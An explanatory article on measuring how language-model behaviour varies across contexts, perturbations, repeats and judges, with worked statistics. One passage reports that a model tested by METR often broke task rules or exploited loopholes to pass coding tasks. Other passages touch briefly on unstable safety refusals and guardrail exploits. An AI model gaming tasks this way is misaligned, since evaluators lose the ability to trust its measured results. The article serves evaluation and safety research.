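# Measuring the spread and the worst case of a language model's behaviour across contexts

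## Why an average score can hide where a model fails

A language model computes probabilities for the text that could follow its input and draws its answer from them, so the same input can lead to different answers. Evaluators usually summarise this behaviour in one number. They give the model a set of inputs, collect an answer to each, have a person or another model mark the bad answers, and publish the share that are bad. That share is an average, and a model with a good average may still fail badly and consistently with a particular wording, setting or training run. Researchers in statistics, reliability engineering and AI safety have started to measure how much behaviour varies around the average and how bad the worst of it is.

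A few terms first. The context is everything the model receives before it answers: the system prompt (standing instructions, usually from the developer), the user's message, any documents, the results of tools, and the earlier turns of the conversation. Write $x$ for a context. Its failure probability, $p(x)$, is the chance that one sampled answer in that context shows the unwanted behaviour, which may be a wrong sum, a deleted file or a working recipe for poison, depending on what the evaluator set out to count. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this quantity the elicitation probability and define it as

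$$p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[B(o) = 1],$$

where $D(x)$ is the distribution of the model's answers to $x$, and $B(o)$ equals 1 if the answer $o$ shows the behaviour. A single answer gives only a yes or a no. To estimate $p(x)$ an evaluator has to draw many answers to the same $x$ and count. Jones and colleagues found that many queries have a failure probability below 1% that is still not zero, including attempts to extract dangerous instructions that the model refuses nearly every time.

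The average score then estimates the mean of $p(x)$ over the contexts that somebody chose. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that the makers of a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) control which questions it includes, but normally give each question only one hand-written phrasing, and all the phrasings come from the same few people or the same pipeline. Other writers could have asked the same questions in different words and obtained a different mean.

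### Two models that both fail 1% of the time

Suppose two models are tested in the same 1,000 contexts. Model A fails 1% of the time in every context, while model B always fails in ten contexts and never fails in the other 990. Both models have an average failure rate of 1%.

An evaluator who collects one answer per context sees ten failures from B and about ten from A, whose count has a standard deviation of about three and is exactly ten roughly one time in eight. Ten failures therefore fit either model. If the evaluator instead draws contexts at random from a large pool with the same proportions, no statistical test on single answers can tell the models apart, because each answer has a 1% chance of being a failure whichever model produced it. Testing the model again on the ten failed contexts will almost certainly show which one it is, because B fails all ten again, while A most likely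 fails none of them (the probability is $0.99^{10}$, about 90%).

The algebra behind this is short. Let $Y$ be 1 when an answer fails and 0 when it does not. The law of total variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \mathrm{Var}(p).$$

Within a fixed context, $Y$ is a Bernoulli variable with variance $p(1-p)$, and the average of this variance over all contexts is the within-context variance. The other term, the between-context variance, measures how much the failure probability varies from one context to another.

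| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of $p$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Within contexts, $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 | 0 |
| Between contexts, $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ | 0 | 0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.0099 |
| Total, $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

The totals agree because the $\mathbb{E}[p^2]$ parts cancel when the two terms are expanded and added, which leaves $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the mean. The total variance of a yes-or-no score therefore depends only on the mean, so an evaluator can't tell from an error bar computed from single answers whether the model resembles A or B. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the same identity for language-model tests and calls the between-context term "data variance" and the within-context term "prediction variance".

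Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, raise the same problem for agents, which are models that act through tools. Two agents can have the same accuracy even if one always fails on the same few tasks and the other fails at random on any task. They ran every task five times and scored consistency as the average of $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeeded. Since $(2p-1)^2 = 1 - 4p(1-p)$ and $p(1-p)$ is the within-context variance, the score falls as that variance rises. With exact probabilities, model A scores 0.96 and model B scores 1, the maximum. B scores higher because its ten failures recur on every run, so a consistency score should be reported with a list of the failing contexts.

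The difference between A and B does not always matter. If strangers arrive independently, with contexts in the same proportions as the test, and each asks one question, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ questions is $1 - 0.99^n$ for both models (63% at a hundred questions), so the average is enough. Jo and Wilson also discuss the view that benchmarks are engineering heuristics, valuable because a plain average is quick to compute and easy to communicate. They do not call this view illegitimate, but they object when people then use the numbers to make larger claims without restating the underlying assumptions.

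The average is no longer enough when those conditions don't hold. A user who gets a bad answer from A can ask again and will get a good one 99 times in 100, but asking again never helps in B's ten bad contexts. An attacker who wants the failure needs about a hundred tries on A, but only one on B after finding one of those contexts. And if traffic shifts so that the ten bad contexts make up 5% of it, B's failure rate rises to 5% while A's stays the same.

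A small test can miss both models' failures, but for different reasons. If an evaluator samples 100 of the 1,000 contexts and takes one answer from each, A shows no failures 37% of the time and B 35%. With ten answers from each of the same 100 contexts, A is almost certain to show a failure, but B still shows none 35% of the time, because repeats can't reveal failures in contexts the evaluator left out. An evaluator with a fixed budget has to divide it between repeats and new contexts, and the right division depends on whether the model fails like A or like B, which no one knows beforehand.

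Real models fall somewhere between A and B, and where they fall depends on what the evaluator scores. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the total variation to differences between repeated answers from the same model to the same prompt. For fluency, one of the measures, the prompt accounted for about 4% of the variance and repetition for about 34%, so comparing two prompts on one answer each would mostly have measured noise. According to the paper, most evaluation work runs each prompt only once.

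### What an evaluator can vary

A perturbation is a deliberate change to the context, the settings or the training, made to see whether behaviour changes. Before making any, an evaluator can simply run the same input again. Repetition alone produces variation, which on long tasks can determine whether the model succeeds. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that an agent operating a desktop may complete a task once and then fail it on the next run. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's sampling is, to zero wherever a model allowed it, but consistency was still low across all 15 models. The remaining causes they list include the order of floating-point arithmetic and the load on a shared server, which a user cannot see or control.

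Then there are changes of context and of settings: rewording the question, reordering the fields that a tool returns, adding an earlier conversation, raising the temperature. It is tempting to treat the results as more noise and average them away. Jo and Wilson argue against this, and their argument is worth setting out because much of the statistics depends on it. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for human examinees, treats an observed score as a true score plus random error with mean zero. For a language model they write instead

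$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the observed score on item $i$ and $\theta_i$ is the underlying ability on it. The functions $s$, $r$ and $g$ are systematic shifts caused by the phrasing $x_i$, settings $h$ such as temperature, and surroundings $c$ such as the system prompt; only $\epsilon_i$ is random. The phrasing term drops out only if its shifts average to zero over all the natural ways of asking the question, which can't be checked with a benchmark that has one phrasing per question. Jo and Wilson advise evaluators to state which factors they averaged over and which they held fixed. In their experiments, they varied the phrasing and held the sampling settings and the surrounding conversation constant.

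*Brittlebench* (2026) extends the variance identity with separate terms for item difficulty, sensitivity to the prompt and variation between runs.

The most fundamental change is to train the model again. A different seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run) produces different weights, which may change any of the $p(x)$. Wang counts training seeds, training settings and the number of training steps among the sources of noise in a score. Repeating the training takes far more compute than repeating a question, so most published scores come from one trained copy, and separate experiments are needed to measure how much retrained copies would differ.

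The configuration is the full system under test, which the evaluator holds fixed. It includes the weights, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the tools, the safety filters and the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The system prompt is also part of the context, because the model reads it. Since $p(x)$ is a property of a configuration, attaching it to a model's name alone can mislead. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and measured results for the exact configuration in use, and that a change of prompt, tool or workflow calls for a retest of whatever it affects. Signatories to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety &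 Security Chapter* page, likewise recognise that risk assessment should consider the system architecture, the surrounding software and the computing resources available when the model runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee these.

### Ability, tendency and the worst case

A failure probability can reflect what a model is able to do or what it is inclined to do. One success, however contrived the context, is enough to show an ability, but a tendency depends on how $p(x)$ behaves across many contexts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call such systematic tendencies propensities. They distinguish them from capabilities because more of a capability never hurts, while too much or too little of a propensity can cause failure. Their example is a system that likes red and must pick whichever of two pots holds more money. A slight liking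 for red makes it choose wrongly when the red pot holds \$100 and the blue one \$101, but does no harm when the blue pot holds \$200. A test made mostly of close calls would therefore give this system a poor score, while a test of easy choices would give the same system a good one. The researchers object to reporting a propensity as a single number because that number depends on the mix of situations in the test.

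An evaluator also cannot infer a model's tendency to do something from its ability to do it. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if they had dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to the propensity to use such tools under pressure.

Which model looks better also depends on which part of the spread one reports. In the median context, model B looks better than model A, with a failure probability of zero against 1%. Over the worst ten contexts, A still fails 1% of the time and B always fails. A tail average, which is the mean failure probability over a stated worst share of contexts, would show this difference. Failures also differ in severity, so Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score. Otherwise, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would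 still get a respectable average score.

The worst case includes contexts that nobody has tried. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible behaviour, which established methods cannot yet estimate with high confidence. It cites a competition in which participants found over 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 production systems. Even without an attacker, a context too rare to appear in any test can still turn up in use, because evaluation sets, as Jones and colleagues note, hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

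Measuring the spread takes many more model calls than a single pass through a benchmark. Its value depends on whether it finds failures that the average hid, like those in B's ten contexts, or mostly puts a wider error bar on a score that evaluators already had. It also depends on how well the findings hold outside the tested configuration. People use these systems with other prompts, tools and filters than the evaluator did, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that some problems, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real-world use.

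## Choosing the perturbations and scoring the answers

Any set of test contexts represents a larger population of contexts, even if the evaluator hasn't said which one. A hundred rewordings written by a language model show how the tested system responds to that model's prose. The results apply to customers typing on their phones only to the extent that those customers write like the model that produced the rewordings.

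Adding phrasings to a benchmark that has only one per question widens its coverage. But nobody can observe the distribution of natural ways to ask a question, so no generator can match it. Jo and Wilson count the choice of generator as one of the evaluator's modelling decisions.

Before writing variants, it helps to establish who types the requests, in which languages, with what documents attached and under which system prompt. Logs from a running product are the best source of real wordings, where privacy rules allow their use. Before launch there are no logs, so the evaluator has to guess and should say so. Estimating how often users will meet a failure requires variants in roughly the proportions users would write them. A search for weak spots can include more typing errors and odd layouts than users would produce, but the average over such a set doesn't predict that rate.

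Generated variants can differ greatly from real use. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write twelve templates (fixed text placed around each question) for a reading comprehension test. The templates include a game show, a legal deposition and a message from a galactic archive. A score that stays steady across all twelve is good evidence of robustness, but the spread across them is not an estimate of the spread in ordinary use.

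### Changes that keep the question and changes that alter it

A changed answer is an inconsistency if the perturbation leaves the question as it was, but it may be right if the perturbation alters the situation. Evaluators vary contexts along seven main dimensions, only some of which alter the situation.

| Dimension | Example | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Options labelled 1 to 4 instead of A to D | Inconsistency |
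| Paraphrase | Synonyms, or an active sentence made passive | Inconsistency, if the question really is the same |
| Irrelevant material | A paragraph of history before a sum | Inconsistency |
| Persona | The user says she is a nurse | Wrong for a sum, possibly right for a drug dose |
| System prompt | The developer forbids legal advice | Right, if the question is a legal one |
| Pressure | A deadline, or a threat to replace the model | Right if the answer gets shorter, wrong if the model breaks a rule |
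| Language | The same question in Swahili | Inconsistency for arithmetic, possibly right for local law |

How to score an answer depends on the question as much as on the perturbation, so it helps to record before the test, for each pair of question and perturbation, whether the answer must stay the same, may change or must change. The pairs where the answer must change serve as a control, because a consistency score alone would reward a model that ignores its context and answers exactly as before after the developer has changed the rules.

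Most of the published evidence concerns format, wording and irrelevant material. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which accuracy fell when researchers added unrelated text to school mathematics problems, or in which model rankings changed with the order and labels of the answer options. In one experiment that came close to testing persona, researchers added irrelevant patient characteristics to medical questions, and some models were highly sensitive to stereotypes that would not mislead a clinician.

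Testing in several languages also makes scoring harder. Evaluators often use a judge, a model that decides whether an answer shows the behaviour. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that developers train and evaluate judges mostly on English. A worse score in Swahili may therefore come from the judge's errors rather than the tested model's behaviour.

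### Writing the variants and checking them

Changing one thing at a time makes the results easier to interpret. For a mathematics test, Hua and colleagues changed both the worked examples in the prompt and the text around the question, and several of their twelve templates differ only in the examples. That design is fine for measuring total spread, but it can't separate the effects of the two changes.

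Kostić and colleagues varied vocabulary and grammar separately. For vocabulary, they had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model replace words with synonyms and list every substitution, which makes checking much easier. For grammar, they used parsing software to find each sentence's subject, object and clauses, and fixed rules to determine which of eight transformations could apply. For instance, a sentence could go from active to passive only if it had a subject and a direct object and its main verb was not "have". The Llama model then applied one of the permitted transformations.

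Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, covered more dimensions but had less control over each. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and calculation. It applied five strategies to each instruction: paraphrasing, adding unrelated background, changing the register (such as to legal or casual), making the wording deliberately vague, and adding typing errors. Each instruction had two variants per strategy plus the original, which gave eleven prompts per instruction and 132,000 in all.

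To check whether the five strategies changed prompts in different ways, they converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then measured the direction from each original prompt's embedding to its rewrite's. The average cosine similarity between the directions of different strategies was about 0.22, where 1 would mean the same direction.

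Embedding similarity is a poor test of whether a variant still asks the same question. The vague rewrites had the smallest average embedding distance from their originals, about 0.07, and the rewrites with typing errors had the largest, about 0.36. Yet a typing error seldom changes what a user wants, while adding "roughly" or "if applicable" can turn a requirement into an option. An evaluator who kept only the variants with high similarity would therefore discard the ones with typing errors first.

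Replacing words with synonyms can also break a question. One of Kostić and colleagues' examples asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others. The correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory. After substitution it reads "Ladder of necessities", and the rival option "Expectancy-value" becomes "Anticipation-benefit". The rewriting model changed these terms despite being instructed to preserve technical terms. A student who had learned the theory might still work out the answer, but the question now also tests whether they can recognise reworded terms. The paper does not report whether human readers checked how often this happened.

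People need to do this check, at least for a sample of the variants. One reader who hasn't seen the original can answer the variant, to test whether the answer key is still correct. Another can compare the two versions and look for an answer that would satisfy one and not the other. Both should finish before the model's results come in, because an evaluator who inspects only the variants that the model failed will discard faulty variants only from among the failures, which inflates the model's score. Where the full set is too large to read, a random sample from each strategy gives an estimate of the share of broken variants. If 8% of the variants changed the question, they alone could explain a fall of up to eight points in the score.

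### What the studies of wording found

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reported the usually cited figure for format sensitivity, a difference of up to 76 accuracy points between prompts that differed only in formatting, such as spacing, capital letters and separators. This was the largest gap found, and it came from LLaMA-2-13B, a small 2023 model, answering after a few worked examples. It is not a guide to the typical effect on a current model.

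Kostić and colleagues tested 23 newer models, from about 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, on three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, SQuAD has questions whose answers appear in a given passage, and AMEGA has open-ended questions about clinical cases, with answers scored by a judge against medical guidelines. Each item was tested in its original wording, in a version with synonyms, and in a version with changed grammar. The last two columns of the table give Kendall's τ, which measures how closely the models' ranking on the changed items agrees with their original ranking (1 means the same order).

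| Benchmark | Average drop, synonyms | Average drop, grammar | τ, synonyms | τ, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, points) | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (F1, points) | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Twenty-three models form 253 pairs, so a τ of 0.98 means that two or three pairs changed order, and 0.87 means about sixteen did. On SQuAD, GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th after the grammatical changes because its score fell less than those of models ranked close to it. Such shifts matter when choosing between two models whose scores are a point apart.

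The MMLU result is harder to interpret. Synonyms lowered the models' scores most there, but their ranking barely changed, and larger models lost more (the correlation between size and loss was 0.84). Kostić and colleagues conclude that scale can make a model more fragile. Questions broken by the rewriting would produce the same pattern, since they lower the scores only of models that knew the answer. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7% on the originals, about chance with four options, and lost 0.9 points, while GPT-5-mini started at 80.0% and lost 9.3. On SQuAD, where the rewriting left the answer string in the passage untouched, the larger models lost less. Without a count of the broken questions, it is impossible to tell how much of the 7.72-point loss is due to the models.

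Xie and colleagues collected one answer from Qwen-plus to each of their 132,000 prompts and had Grok-4-fast score it from 1 to 100. For each group of eleven they computed the mean and the standard deviation, and across the 12,000 groups they fitted

$$\text{mean} = 93.60 - 1.083 \times \text{standard deviation},$$

which accounts for 70% of the variance. They call this a scaling law and infer that prompts which work well are also robust. Much of the relation could be arithmetic, though. If ten answers score 90 and the remaining one scores 35, the mean falls from 90 to 85 while the standard deviation rises from 0 to about 16, and it makes no difference whether the low score came from a weak prompt, a damaged variant or bad luck in sampling.

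The scoring also widened the measured spread. The judge scored all eleven answers together and was instructed to give different scores for even subtle differences. It was given only the original instruction, so it scored an answer to a deliberately vague request against the stricter request, which the model had never received.

In their other, more informative experiment, a program rewrote prompts to include technical terms and explicit directions. For coding tasks, the standard deviation of the judge's scores fell from 12.96 to 7.73 while the mean rose from 77.17 to 83.22. For creative writing, the standard deviation halved, but the mean also fell, from 78.85 to 72.55. In one illustration, a request for a function that sorts a list became a request that named the QuickSort algorithm. The new request has fewer correct answers, so the answers vary less. Part of what looks like instability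 under rewording therefore arises because a loose request allows many correct answers.

### How much of the spread comes from the scoring

The SQuAD results hint at a more general problem, because synonyms lowered the score less when the scoring was more tolerant of how the model worded its answer. Averaged over the 23 models, the drop was 4.2 points under exact match with the reference answer, 3.4 points under F1, which gives credit for shared words, and 1.8 points under a measure of similarity in meaning. The three scales are not strictly comparable.

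Hua and colleagues made this objection to the whole literature on prompt sensitivity. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve templates for each, and scored the answers in two ways. The first was log-likelihood scoring, the conventional method for multiple-choice questions, which ignores what the model writes and takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability. In the second, a judge read the question, the correct answer and the model's written answer, and decided whether the two answers matched.

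On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2 (9 billion parameters) ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under log-likelihood scoring. The standard deviation was 0.28, compared with 0.005 under the judge. Guessing would give a score of 0.25, so in the worst template log-likelihood scoring failed to detect any of the model's knowledge. This may be because some templates ask for a sentence such as "I have chosen option [choice]", in which the letter comes last, so the probability of a bare letter at the start of the answer is a poor measure of which option the model would choose.

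The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for Gemma-2 under the judge, which can't be right. Twelve scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 0.035, but the paper reports a smaller one, and a separate table confirms it. A range of 0.017 would fit the reported deviation.

The result does not depend on using a model judge. For the MATH benchmark, the conventional method used algebra software to test whether two expressions were equal, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. The effect also appears in an older model. The standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is from the same generation as the model behind the 76-point figure, fell from 0.141 to 0.018. Scoring may well have inflated some early findings, but Hua and colleagues did not rerun Sclar and colleagues' experiment.

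The table shows how far the objection applies. It compares the two scoring methods on the same four open models, using the average rank correlation between pairs of templates. The last column comes from a separate check, in which three students marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, log-likelihood | Rank correlation, judge | Questions on which all 12 templates agreed |
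|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, better scoring still didn't settle the ranking of the four models. On 24 of the 50 questions, Gemma-2 was right under some templates and wrong under others. Agreement across all twelve templates is a demanding standard, since a 5% chance of deviating under each one would already bring the agreement rate down to 54%. Still, a model's average score can stay steady while many of its answers change. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to 100 of 200 questions and, each time the template changes, has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the others right. Its score then has a standard deviation of only 2.5 percentage points. Hua and colleagues showed that average scores are steadier than people thought,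 but individual answers varied more in their human check.

Their templates also changed only the text around the question, while Kostić and colleagues rewrote the questions and the options. The two results are compatible. All six benchmarks have an answer key, so the judge only had to compare two texts. No key exists for whether an answer gives usable help with a weapon or whether an agent overstepped its instructions, so the judge has to apply a definition, and its mistakes may vary with the wording just as the model's answers do.

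A strict scoring rule is sometimes appropriate. If a program will read the model's output and crash on a missing bracket, a correct answer in the wrong format is a failure.

### Three time horizons from one set of runs

The choice of scoring rule can matter more than any rewording. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of advanced models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 by its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, at which the model succeeds half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day.

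The model often broke a task's rules or exploited a loophole in the task. METR detected this more often than in any public model it had run in the same scaffold, and found that the result depended heavily on how it identified and treated those runs. The trade publication Research & Development World gives the three estimates.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours |
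| Leave out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, with no change to the model, the tasks or the prompts. Each scoring rule measures something different. Counting the cheating runs as failures shows how long a task the model will finish without cheating, but understates its ability wherever it cheated on something it could have done honestly. Counting them as successes credits work that the model may not have done. Leaving them out would be neutral only if cheating were unrelated to the task, and here it removed the data for several of the long tasks. Transformer describes the lost tasks as some of the most informative, which explains the very wide interval. METR regards none of the three numbers as a robust measurement.

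More runs would narrow the interval around each of the three estimates, but the estimates would still differ. The most an evaluator can do is choose one rule before seeing the results, and also publish the estimates from the other rules when they lead to a different conclusion.

### Checking the extraction rule and the judge

An extraction rule is the code that finds the final answer in a model's output. The quickest check is to measure, for each template, the share of outputs in which the rule finds no answer. If that share is 1% in one template and 30% in another, much of the spread probably comes from the code. These outputs belong in a separate category until someone has read a sample, because marking them wrong mixes extraction failures with the model's wrong answers. Testing the rule on a few dozen invented outputs also helps, if some have correct answers in an unusual layout and others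 have wrong answers in the expected layout.

Scoring with a judge model takes more work, because the judge can give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that task. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on at least eight tasks, but on one task 56% of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts differed from its most common one (this can exceed half because ties were allowed). Setting the temperature to zero cut the two judges' averages to 2.8% and 7.9%.

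The two judges preferred the same answer in 22 of the 29 tasks. On a subset of ten tasks, Yagubyan also reworded the judge's instructions without changing their meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The judge's prompt is also a context, so it is worth testing a few variations of it too.

These rates come from a small study of two older models from one company, using pairs of answers that Yagubyan chose because they were close in quality. Verdicts on whether an agent deleted a file should be far steadier. In the study, the majority of eleven verdicts matched the majority of fifty about 95% of the time. But voting removes only random error, so if a judge consistently mistakes a polite refusal for compliance, the majority verdict will be wrong too.

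Systematic error of this kind can distort comparisons between models. Beyer and colleagues ran two widely used judges of harmful content over more than five million answers, and the two judges' failure rates for the same model differed by up to 24%. The gap varied even among four models derived from Mistral 7B. Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting results from several judges and checking about 100 answers by hand for each new method.

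The algebra shows when 100 is enough. Let $p$ be the true failure rate, $f$ the share of good answers that the judge wrongly flags, and $m$ the share of failures that it misses. The measured rate is

$$q = p(1-m) + (1-p)f, \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{q-f}{1-m-f}.$$

If the true failure rate is 0.1% and the judge has no misses and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the measured failure rate is 1.1%, and ten of every eleven flagged answers are fine. A hand check of 100 good answers would easily expose an error of 24 points, but it is too small to validate a judge used to find rare failures. A judge with a 3% false-alarm rate would still pass all 100 about one time in twenty. When failures are rare, people can usually read every flagged answer and remove the false alarms. Finding misses is harder and requires checking a large random sample of the answers that the judge passed.

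The choice of judge can also distort the measured spread while barely changing the average. When Hua and colleagues scored Gemini 2.0 Flash on ARC-Challenge with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the standard deviation across templates was 0.005. With Gemini itself as the judge, it was 0.020, although the mean moved by less than one point. Evaluators should rescore saved answers with another judge before claiming that one model is more sensitive to wording than another. This requires no new calls to the tested model.

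## Repeating the same input

Suppose a model fails 20% of the time in some context, and paraphrasing that context doesn't change the failure rate. An evaluator who collects one answer to each version will still see the verdict change 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), and none of those changes will be due to the paraphrase. To support a claim about a perturbation, the evaluator has to ask the original question several times and measure how often the verdict changes without it.

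### Temperature, seeds and rounding

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score $z_i$ for each possible next token $i$, and the software draws a token with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. With two candidates that score 2 and 1, the better one comes up 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 97% of the time at 0.3. At zero the software makes no draw and takes the token with the highest score, a method known as greedy decoding. The seed only fixes the draws, so at temperature zero it should have no effect, and the same input should always give the same text.

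Even at temperature zero, a language model often returns different text when it is given the same input again. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to open models five times each at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B returned exactly the same text all five times for 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%. The likely cause is the order of floating-point arithmetic, which Rabanser and colleagues also listed. A graphics processor rounds after each addition, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, which can change with the other requests in the same batch. This small difference can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the model picks. Because the model reads its own output as it writes, everything after that token may differ too. Larsen left the software's determinism settings at their defaults, and stricter settings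 might remove much of this variation.

The judge also adds noise, which an evaluator can measure by having it score the same answers several times, as Yagubyan did. Qwen 2.5 gave identical answers all five times to 154 requests, and Larsen's judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled those identical answers inconsistently for 9 of them. Qwen's label changed on 81 requests at temperature zero, so the judge alone produced at least 9 of those changes. If its labels varied at the same rate on the other requests, the judge could account for about 50 of the 81.

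### Testing whether a perturbation changed the answers

When the behaviour is a yes or no, the test compares failure counts. If the model fails in 2 of 30 repeats of the original context and 8 of 30 repeats of the perturbed one, the test pools the 60 verdicts, splits them at random into two groups of 30, and repeats the split many times. The groups differ by six or more failures in about 8% of the splits, so this fourfold rise in failures is compatible with chance at the usual 5% threshold.

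*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) extends this idea to unlabelled free text. The null hypothesis is that the original context $x$ and the perturbed context $x'$ give the same distribution of answers. The test has four steps.

1. Draw $k$ answers to $x$ and $k$ answers to $x'$.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding and compute the cosine similarity of pairs of answers. Pairs of original answers form one set of similarities, $P_0$. Pairs that join an original answer to a perturbed one form another, $P_1$.
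3. Compute the distance $\omega$ between the two sets. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide.
4. Pool the $2k$ answers, split them at random into two groups of $k$, and recompute the distance. Do this $B$ times and count the splits, $c$, whose distance is at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is $(1+c)/(1+B)$.

If the perturbation had no effect, the "perturbed" labels are arbitrary, and the observed distance should look like a typical distance computed after shuffling them. The test has to shuffle the labels across answers rather than across similarities, because each answer appears in many pairs, which makes the similarities correlated. Shuffling needs no further model calls.

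The shuffled baseline matters because $\omega$ is well above zero even when there is no detectable change. In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues put a role instruction such as "act as a doctor" before a healthcare question. For GPT-4, the doctor role gave a distance of 0.22, which was not significant, and the comedian role gave a significant distance of 0.32. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, but five of the eight tests of non-medical roles on those two models were significant. Smaller models did not show this pattern. Gemma-2-9B, for example, shifted significantly under three medical roles and none of the non-medical ones.

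These results cover eight roles and nine models, or 72 tests, of which 18 are significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce three or four. Rauba and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction when running many tests, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold falls to about 0.0007, and at most two of the 18 could pass it. The tests together are therefore good evidence that roles matter for some models, but they don't firmly establish an effect for any single role and model. An evaluator who plans many perturbations needs more repeats of each and enough shuffles to reach the lower threshold, since the smallest p-value that $B$ shuffles can give is $1/(1+B)$.

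The test detects only changes that alter the similarity scores. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" may have very similar embeddings, so a result of no significant change doesn't show that the advice stayed the same. Rauba and colleagues also found that p-values depended on the choice of embedding model and that longer prompts made changes harder to detect. With enough repeats, even a trivial change of style becomes statistically significant, so the effect size has to be reported with the p-value.

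A significant shift may also be the right response. Rauba and colleagues therefore compared changes that should not affect medical advice, such as the patient's name, with changes that should, such as a cholesterol reading that moves the patient into another risk group. They counted how often the test detected each kind. Phi-3 did best when they allowed 1% false detections, but Mistral-7B did best when they allowed 5%.

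### How often refusals change

Larsen's main experiment tested safety by repeating requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, on four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters (the two already named plus Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B). Each model answered every request under 20 sampling configurations (five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1), for 70,080 answers in all. The judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

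On average, 24.9% of requests received more than one label across the 20 answers, ranging from 18.4% for Gemma to 27.7% for Qwen 3. When only the five seeds varied, the share was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. These shares are lower partly because they come from five answers instead of 20. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, five answers will include a disagreement 23% of the time, and 20 answers will include one 64% of the time. A flip rate therefore means little without the number of repeats, and rates based on different numbers of repeats aren't comparable.

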